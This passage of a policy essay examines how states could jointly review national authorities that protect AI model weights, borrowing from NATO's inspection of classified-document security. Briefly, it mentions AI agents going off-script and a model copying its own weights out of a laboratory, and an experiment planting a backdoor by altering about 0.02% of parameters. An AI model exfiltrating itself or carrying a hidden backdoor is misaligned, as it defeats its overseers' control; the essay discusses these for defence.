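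A clean result from four random sites is weak evidence that all 20 are sound, because a country with two bad sites would get that result 63% of the time. The reviewers would have to visit 14 sites to have a better than 90% chance of reaching a bad one, and they would then in effect be doing the authority's work.

Faults could also last for years before the joint office found them. If it visits Canada every 24 months, the next visit comes on average 12 months after a fault arises at a random moment. The reviewers then have only a one-in-five chance of choosing the right site, so they would need five visits on average to pick it. If nobody else found the fault, it would last about nine years (12 months plus four more cycles of 24). Visiting the sites in a fixed order would cut the average wait to five years, but a company that had just been visited would know that the reviewers would not return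 for ten years.

So the joint office is poor at finding bad laboratories, but much better at finding national authorities that inspect badly. If Canadian inspectors never measured the speed of outgoing links, for example, all their reports would have the same gap, and the reviewers would see it whichever files they opened.

### Whose secrets are they?

Denmark holds Norwegian and Portuguese documents as well as its own, so if NATO's inspectors criticise its security, Norway and Portugal can stop sending more. A Canadian AI authority would mainly protect model weights that belong to Canadian companies. Other governments would have good reason to care how well it did this, since a thief could use a stolen model against anyone, but they would have nothing to withhold from Canada if it did badly.

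A state also has its own reasons to protect its companies' weights. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of leading laboratories as a national responsibility, not a business decision for the companies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. A government that agreed with them would want to know where its laboratories were weak. But it might prefer to hear this from its own intelligence agencies than from foreign inspectors, and it would not take full account of the harm a theft could do in other countries.

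NATO's logic applies much better when a company runs its model abroad. Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of its weights in a Norwegian data centre to serve European customers, so that Norway is guarding an American secret. If a joint review found that Norwegian officials had never inspected the data centre, the American government could press the company to serve those customers from somewhere else. The Norwegian operator would lose a contract and complain to its ministers, who might then fund inspectors.

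Copies held abroad are therefore a sensible place to start. However, withdrawing a model is less reliable than refusing to send the next document, because the owner has to trust the host to delete its copy.

Access to chips could provide similar leverage. In 2025 Baker and colleagues noted that the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which also blocked harmless uses. They suggested that governments might be able to relax such bans and still meet their security aims if they could check how buyers used the chips. A joint office could offer a country that wants chips larger deliveries after each good review. The country would have a clear reason to cooperate, as candidates for NATO membership did, but that reason would likewise weaken once it had the chips it wanted.

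Neither method puts much pressure on a state that designs the chips and trains the models itself. According to Scher and Thiergart, if the United States kept its lead with export controls and very strong security, it might be able to control frontier development through domestic regulation alone, at least for a while. An American official who believed that would see little need to let foreigners review the regulator.

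### What replaces the registry?

A NATO inspector can use numbered copies to check whether a ministry still has the documents it received. An inspector would learn much less by counting copies of model weights, because a thief can copy them without the new copy appearing in any register.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, someone could send them out of the building in about 27 minutes. If a physical device limited the link to one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 185 days. An inspector can test the limit in an afternoon, and the device keeps working between visits. The draft standard includes such a limit so that thieves would struggle to remove the weights even if the other defences had failed.

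The same limit would partly restore the registry. A company could no longer send weights between two of its enclaves over the network, so under the draft it would have to carry them on encrypted drives. It could number each drive, collect a receipt at both ends and record the drive's destruction, and inspectors could check these records as NATO's inspectors check COSMIC papers. Researchers would find this slow, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that it might make training across several distant sites impractical.

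A digital signature can confirm that a model file matches the original, but it can't show how many copies exist, because a stolen copy has the same valid signature. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies that download published models to check these signatures, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

AI laboratories also have to consider that a model might copy itself, which a classified document can't do. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary advice on AI agents that depart from their instructions, and listed the copying of model weights among the channels that laboratories should restrict (The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to remove itself from a laboratory as an insider threat. They expect defences against foreign intelligence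 services to help, but have left specific measures to later versions of the standard. A reviewer who asks for the list of people with access to the weights should therefore also ask which AI agents have access.

With these methods, reviewers could judge whether the weights would be difficult to steal and whether anyone would notice a theft, but they could not certify that nobody had already stolen them.

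### If the host government is complicit

A critic could say that the design fails when it matters most. If the Canadian government secretly ran a laboratory that broke Canada's promises to the other states, it would leave the site off the authority's list, and the authority's officials might not know that it existed. Random selection wouldn't help, because an unlisted site could never be selected. NATO had a smaller version of this problem when Estonia's head of security was a Russian agent.

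Much of this criticism is right. A system-level review assumes that the authority wants to do its job, and improving the visiting programme wouldn't change that. But the design can make deception harder. The government would have to keep the site's electricity and chips out of the records that reviewers compare with the list, and stop everyone who worked there from talking. The joint office could give laboratory staff a way to report concerns without going through the national authority. Governments could also use their own intelligence, as they presumably would anyway.

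After a visit, the joint office could reasonably write that Canada's authority inspects registered sites competently and that the reviewers found no sign of unregistered ones. It should avoid calling Canada "compliant", because a reader might think this covers sites nobody had seen.

### What the visitors might learn

Companies would worry about their methods at least as much as their weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the earlier framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, identifying 44 kinds of attack and proposing a parallel set of five security levels. A company can concentrate its weights in one place, but its know-how is spread across code, messages and people's heads, and a visitor could pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Even a reviewer with no intention of spying could hardly forget what she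 had heard if she joined a competitor two years later.

Checking the authority instead of the laboratory avoids much of this risk. Reviewers can read a report on door records without learning how a company trains its models. At a sampled site, they can measure links and compare access lists in an office, away from the researchers' screens. States could also bar reviewers from working for a developer for a few years afterwards. That would make it harder to recruit reviewers, since laboratories often want to hire the people best able to judge their security.

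Inspectors would still need to interview staff to get some evidence. Under the draft standard, a visitor to the most secure areas needs a constant escort from the company, and an employee is unlikely to describe a broken rule in front of that escort. Interviews should therefore take place elsewhere, without the escort. The company could reasonably ask that the interviews cover only security.

A list of a laboratory's faults would need at least as much protection as a NATO inspection report. The joint office could leave the details with the national authority and take home only a summary, such as "two of four sites had outgoing links above the limit". The next team could read the full file in Ottawa. But if the authority lost or altered the file, the office would have no full copy to compare it with. The office could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would show whether it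 had been changed without revealing its contents.

### A visit every two years

A company could open a data centre, train a model there and replace that model between two visits. The task force behind the level 5 standard wants laboratories to be able to put the standard's full protection in place within six months of deciding to do so, and a company could presumably relax that protection faster.

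The cheapest remedy is to let events trigger inspections. A new site, a model above an agreed threshold or a serious security incident could each prompt a national inspection within weeks, and the joint office could ask for the inspectors' report. The authority could also send the office a short quarterly return listing the number of sites, the inspections completed and the faults still open. The return could be falsified, but officials may hesitate to sign a false statement.

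Continuous monitoring would be faster still, but it conflicts with the security it is supposed to check. The draft standard prohibits any connection between the network that holds the weights and the outside world, which would rule out a live feed to a foreign office. A thief might also be able to use the feed. Monitors could avoid an outside connection by measuring electricity use or other signals from outside the network, or by recording traffic on a sealed device that an inspector collects in person.

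Much of the equipment for continuous monitoring doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warned that continuous monitoring equipment could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever controls it. They would require several parties to approve its use if it could also shut chips down.

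Event-driven visits would probably be enough for a competent and honest authority. It is hard to justify putting a device on every chip just to detect that an inspector is behind schedule.

### Nobody to review

In the United States, reviewers might struggle to find the right office. The best candidate would be the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026, every major American developer had agreed to let it test models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But the companies take part voluntarily, and testing what a model can do reveals little about who could steal it.

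The centre is also weak. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described it in November as having no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research. A foreign reviewer's report telling the centre to inspect data centres could achieve little.

Other parts of an American system are beginning to appear. From 1 January 2027, an Illinois law will require large developers to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells federal agencies to work with companies on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In December,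 the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The auditors could become the bottom layer of a review system. If a federal office read their reports and checked a sample of their work, a joint office could later examine the federal office. But the auditors' stated task is currently to monitor "model safety", which might not cover theft, and the companies they audit will pay them.

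Reviews can begin before every state has a strong authority. NATO required its members to have authorities and then inspected them while some were still weak. Inspectors told Belgium for years that its authority lacked powers, and Belgium eventually changed its law. In a first review of the United States, reviewers might report only that they couldn't find a federal body with clear power to make a developer protect its weights. American officials who wanted such a body could use that finding in Congress, although members of Congress might resent hearing it from foreigners.

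### Allies, coalitions and rivals

How much of the design is worth copying depends on who takes part.

| | Close allies sharing weights | A wider coalition | Rivals under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others can withhold after a bad report | The next model | Chips, and models hosted abroad | Little, except their own compliance |
| Whether the host will admit weaknesses | Probably | Sometimes, if reports stay confidential | Almost certainly not |
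| What reviewers should mainly examine | The authority, and the shared copies | The authority, and sites they choose at random | Chips and computing, directly |

If the United States gave Britain the weights of a model for military planning, Britain would be holding an American secret, and the Americans could refuse to send the next version. Both governments already have officials who vet people and inspect classified sites. This is close to NATO's original problem, and NATO's solution would probably work. But two or three allies may not need a joint office, because they could send their own specialists to examine one another. An office would be worthwhile only if the group grew or the allies didn't want one another's officials in their laboratories.

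Britain would also have to know that nobody had altered its copy of the weights. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. NATO's registries mainly protect against loss, so an exchange of weights would also need a signature check at every delivery.

It is uncertain whether the US government would share model weights at all. The Trump administration's framework for advanced models was still unpublished in October 2026, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as an open question whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He calls the framework a de facto licensing system, so the federal government may have more control over developers in practice than its published laws give it.

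A wider coalition might have 25 members, of which three train frontier models and most of the others host data centres. A joint office makes sense here, since many members would have little experience in protecting such valuable targets and couldn't afford to examine one another. The hardest question would be who sets the standard. If all 25 decided by consensus, the host countries would have a reason to keep the standard cheap to meet, and the three with laboratories might refuse to let states that had never trained a frontier model tell them how to guard one.

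The three countries might instead offer chips and hosted models to any country that passed a review, while declining to be reviewed themselves. This would still protect the copies of models held abroad. But the original models, the unreleased models and the know-how would stay in the three countries that nobody inspected. The other members could ask for at least one concession, such as a summary of how each of the three checks its own developers.

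Security reviews between rivals make little sense, because each side fears theft by the other most. The United States would be asking Chinese officials to look for weaknesses in its defences against Chinese spies, and China would have the same problem with American inspectors. A promise of confidentiality wouldn't help, since the inspectors' own government would be the main danger.

The two governments share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Without admitting outside inspectors, they could publish the security level they require of their developers, or warn each other when a third party steals a model.

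If rivals also agreed to limits on AI development, they would have to check these in another way, by counting chips and accounting for how they were used. For agreements about what a model can do, Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside a secure part of a chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side can see the other's sensitive data. But they doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state. Until better chips exist, rivals would have to rely mostly on physical access to data centres, which a government may be least willing to grant when its laboratories are ahead.
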